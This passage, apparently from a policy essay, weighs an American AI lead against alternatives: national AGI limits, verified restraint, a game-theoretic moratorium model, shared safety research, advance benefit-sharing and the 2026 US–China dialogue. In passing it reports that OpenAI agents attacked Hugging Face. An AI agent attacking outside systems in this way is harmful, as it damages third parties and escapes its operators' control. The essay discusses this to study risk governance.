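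Defenders of an American lead can reply that these regimes fell because officials and soldiers stopped supporting them, which obedient machines would not do. This difference is real, but Kirkpatrick also had plausible reasons to think communist rule would last. Her example is a warning against accepting almost anything to prevent a tyranny that someone has declared permanent.

One could use the reply more narrowly, judging each policy by how much it lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance and what risks it adds. Protecting models from theft does well on this test, because it makes a Chinese lead less likely and threatens nobody. Looser copyright rules, which OpenAI defended by pointing to China, need much more evidence to pass. Selling surveillance AI to a friendly autocracy fails, because it spreads the kind of repression that a democratic lead is supposed to prevent.

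### Which objections the reply answers

The reply that authoritarian dominance would be worse is strongest against critics who object to American hegemony but offer no way to avoid someone else's. If one power must dominate, most people have good reason to worry less about the United States than about an authoritarian state. But this justifies only the American lead, not any particular terms of sharing. A Kenyan minister could agree that Chinese dominance would be worse and still ask for a vote on the rules, and giving Kenya a vote would not necessarily help China win.

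The reply also partly answers the objection that nobody can verify a leader's intentions. If a European or Japanese government only has to choose between Washington and Beijing, it can choose Washington without proof that the United States will be generous. But it still needs some reason to think that the United States will be a democracy when it has the power to ignore its allies.

The reply doesn't address the danger of losing control of AI. In Tegmark's suicide race, neither government ends up dominating the other, so it doesn't matter which would have ruled better. Someone who thinks authoritarian rule would be nearly as bad as losing control can still choose to take the risk, but that choice doesn't show that the risk is small.

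The reply also doesn't answer the argument that a bid for the lead provokes a race. An American sprint could make China try harder, which would raise the chance of the outcome the sprint was meant to prevent. If racing brought a 30% chance of authoritarian dominance when control was kept, instead of 20%, racing would be better only if *A* was above 0.85.

The reply also cannot persuade the Chinese government, whose consent the strategy eventually needs. Aschenbrenner wants Chinese leaders to accept a promise of non-interference from a country that has justified its lead by describing the Communist Party as a threat to freedom everywhere. If they take that justification seriously, they have less reason to believe the promise.

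## What the critics propose instead

Critics of a bid for the lead still have to explain how the United States and China could get through the arrival of advanced AI if neither tried to lead. Their proposals deserve the same tests as an American lead: whether outsiders can check that governments keep their word, whether one or two countries would decide for everyone else, and what would happen if somebody cheated.

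### National limits on AGI

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI" at full speed and hold back AGI. By tool AI he means controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. AGI would fail these standards until somebody worked out how to control it. A company that did so could make a fortune, which would give companies an incentive to research control.

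Tegmark wants the standards to be numerical. He points out that regulators expect a jet engine's failure rate to stay below 0.0001% per hour and a nuclear reactor's meltdown risk to stay below 0.0001% per year. He would apply the standards to development as well as sale, since an uncontrollable AGI, like an engineered virus, could do damage before it left the laboratory. But nobody knows how to calculate such a figure for AGI, so in practice the standards would ban it for an unknown length of time. Tegmark says waiting another couple of decades would be worth it.

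The plan's main attraction is that it can start without a treaty. Each government restrains its own companies for its own country's safety, so at first no government has to inspect another. This works only as long as the American and Chinese governments both believe AGI is uncontrollable. If Chinese regulators decided that a Chinese company had learned to control AGI, they could license its system, and American regulators who disagreed could do nothing about it. The plan could therefore collapse over a disagreement about risk, even if neither government cheated.

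Regulators would also struggle to tell which systems are tools. In June 2026 they might well have approved the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Tegmark also counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders want to stay in control of it. The United States could follow his plan fully and still pursue military superiority, so the plan addresses loss of control much more than hegemony.

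Tegmark's proposal also gives the United States and China a special role. Once both have their own standards, he expects them to cooperate in "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following suit, because AI companies could otherwise move to countries with weak or corrupt governments. That is a real danger, but countries such as Kenya and Brazil would then have to obey rules set by the United States and China instead of by the United States alone.

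### Verified restraint

Katzke and Futerman want the United States and China to check that neither is building superintelligence. Their plan is easier to verify than Tegmark's standards, because inspectors would look for large data centres instead of judging whether an AI is controllable. Each country could also resume work if it caught the other cheating in time.

This advantage may not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a project needs 100,000 advanced chips today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the same project would need about 400 chips after five years, which would fit in an ordinary building. Verified restraint might therefore give safety researchers several more years, but it couldn't hold superintelligence back indefinitely.

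As the number of chips needed to build superintelligence fell, more countries would become able to build it, and the two governments would have to extend inspections to all of them. Those countries would probably ask for something in return, as they did when they gave up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have one less grievance than under that treaty, because the ban would apply to the strongest countries too.

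### When a moratorium is in a country's interest

A common objection to any moratorium is that a country would be foolish to join one. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in 2025 that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". "Are We Doomed to an AI Race?", the 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues, uses game theory to work out when that claim would be wrong.

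The model has two countries, and each chooses to race or to pause. Racing improves a country's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses takes full precautions, so if it wins there is no catastrophe. A safe win gives the winner 1 and the loser 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Both countries lose *C* in a catastrophe, whoever causes it.

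Take two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), with little uncertainty about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. Racing is then worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above 1.6. Each country will therefore pause if it expects the other to pause and considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

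A country whose rival is racing needs a much stronger reason to pause. Pausing protects it very little, because it has only an 18% chance of winning against the reckless rival, so it should pause only if *C* is above 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a trust dilemma. Below 1.6 both race, and above 8.9 both pause, whatever they expect of each other.

The preprint's formulas give these thresholds for other cases. The leading country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

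| | Pauses if the other pauses, when *C* is above | Pauses even if the other races, when *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Evenly matched, winner takes all** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Evenly matched, loser gets 30% of the value of a safe win** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **Evenly matched, winner takes all, more uncertainty about the technology** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Ahead, winner takes all** | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Behind, winner takes all** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

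Most people would surely consider human extinction more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Governments might still race because they doubt the 15% figure. The model also assumes that a country can go faster only by taking more risk, so it doesn't apply to a government that thinks it can hurry safely, as Aschenbrenner hopes the United States could with a healthy lead.

The "moratorium" in the model is closer to slow, careful development than to a ban, because one of the countries still wins in the end. The model also leaves out inspection, so it can show that two countries would want to pause, but not that either could be sure the other had paused.

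Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter in which more than 30,000 signatories called for a six-month pause, American opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI and the international summits that followed. This evidence is weak for 2026, since President Trump revoked the order, and it reveals little about Beijing's views. The *Qiushi* article on superintelligence is more relevant. Two of the preprint's seven authors also have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded and which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Those ties are a reason for more caution about the claim that a moratorium is getting closer than about the algebra, which readers can check.

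### Safety research without a bid for supremacy

Rendall and colleagues put more hope in safety research than in a ban, which they doubt could be verified or would last. They want the United States to work on AI safety alone and with China, and to share what it learns. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share a safety method that works. As a first step, Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

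The proposal hardly depends on trust. Chinese engineers could test a published American safety method on their own models. Even if China published nothing in return, the United States would be safer because Chinese AI would be safer. Smaller countries could also use the method without anyone's permission.

But better safety methods wouldn't stop a race, and could encourage one. A government that holds back because it fears losing control of AI would no longer have that reason if the problem appeared solved. Safety methods are also harder to share when they improve capabilities. A method that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably would make them better workers and better weapons, and American companies would want to keep it to themselves.

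Rendall and colleagues also discuss steering AI towards uses that favour defenders, such as finding and repairing software flaws. They admit that nobody yet knows how far governments could shift the balance towards defence by doing so.

### Sharing agreed in advance

None of these three proposals gives poorer countries a vote. To give them one, governments would have to agree on how to share AI's benefits before they know who will lead, and set up a body in which the recipients help decide. At that stage, a country that might fall behind has a reason to want generous terms, and one that might lead doesn't yet know what it would be giving up.

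In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a company version of this idea, the Windfall Clause. AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output (now more than a trillion dollars a year). The promise would have little expected cost because few of them thought they would ever earn so much.

Advance sharing could also make restraint easier. In the moratorium model, guaranteeing the loser 30% of the value of a safe win halves the threshold for a mutual pause, from 1.6 to 0.8. But the guarantee has to cover the loser's security as well as its income.

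The closest precedent is the deep seabed. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared seabed minerals the "common heritage of mankind" before anyone had mined them commercially. It created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Every member has a vote in the Authority's assembly. President Reagan refused to sign, partly because the convention would have made mining companies transfer technology. In 1994 governments dropped that requirement and reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States. The Senate still hasn't approved the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for seabed mining, including in areas that the Authority regulates.

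The case is discouraging because the United States, the country most able to act alone, never joined the agreement. It might be even less willing to join one on AI, which is worth far more than seabed minerals. Other countries, including China, did join, so an AI agreement might still be useful without the United States. But American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, which would leave members with little to share.

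Parts of such an agreement would be easy to check. Auditors can examine a company's revenue, and a hospital would know at once if it lost access to a model. To survive cheating, the body would need to hold something valuable before anyone wins, such as chips in several countries or money that companies had already paid in. The voting rules would also matter. In the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on financial contributions, the United States has about 16.5% of them, enough to block any decision that needs 85%. Equal votes would please small countries but give Washington and Beijing less reason to join.

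### The US-China dialogue

In 2026 the United States and China began to test the critics' hopes on a much smaller scale. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to hold government talks on AI, according to DawatMedia24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*. They had one earlier agreement to build on, from 2024, when Xi and President Biden accepted that humans must control decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

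At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi set up what the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups.

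The incident channel resembles a hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on what counts as serious. Kyle Chan expected them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

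Neither government could be sure that the other was reporting everything, though hiding an attack abroad would be risky because the victims might trace it. More fundamentally, a government can't report what its companies haven't noticed, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Bessent set modest aims for the next meeting in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the two sides had agreed to establish the incident channel, and warned against illusions about their differences. Days later, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. China objected and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

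The two governments described the results differently. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

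This pledge would be very hard to verify, because an outsider can't tell whether an officer weighed a decision or simply approved whatever the AI recommended. Armies want to control their weapons anyway, so the pledge would require little sacrifice and do little to show that either government has peaceful intentions.

On 20 November Trump went further and announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared they would weaken American leadership. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

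Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) notes that Trump portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players. Beijing officially wants the United Nations to have the central role. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes a Chinese spokesman who presented the bilateral talks as a step towards AI "for good and for all". China has also founded its own cooperation organisation. But only the United States and China took part in the Super Intelligence Dialogue, so any guardrails it produces will be the work of two governments.

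### Whether a deal needs a lead

Defenders of a lead-then-share strategy answer that rivals make serious concessions only to a stronger opponent. Aschenbrenner's offer to China rests on this idea. Trump said the United States had entered his Asian trip from "a position of unmatched economic and diplomatic strength". Bessent praised the agreement on military AI but insisted that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a professor of economics in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

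The limited results of 2026 give defenders some support. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that current relations allow. His reason, VOA reports, is that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. On this view, a longer American lead would make a better deal possible. Critics can reply that the two governments agreed to talk when the lead was only a few months, and that tighter chip controls then put the talks at risk.

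Arms control offers examples for both sides. The defenders' best case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. When NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of negotiations. It returned in 1985 and eventually agreed to scrap its own missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then, so American strength isn't the only explanation. The critics can cite the first treaty limiting missile defences, which came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based missiles. They can also cite the Baruch Plan, which failed in 1946, when the American lead was at its greatest.

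The moratorium model helps explain why a lead might help or hinder an agreement. Suppose both countries consider a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe win is good. If they are evenly matched, they can both pause, provided they trust each other. If one is well ahead, it pauses but the other races to overtake it. If they instead consider a catastrophe five times as bad, evenly matched countries still need trust to pause, but a country with a large lead will pause whatever its rival does, and the rival's best response is to pause too.

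A lead can therefore replace trust, but only if the trailing country is frightened enough of losing control. In the model, a longer lead makes that country harder to satisfy, because it has less chance of winning a careful contest. To turn its lead into an agreement, the American government would have to convince Beijing that the danger was real, and it would be more convincing if it had slowed down itself.
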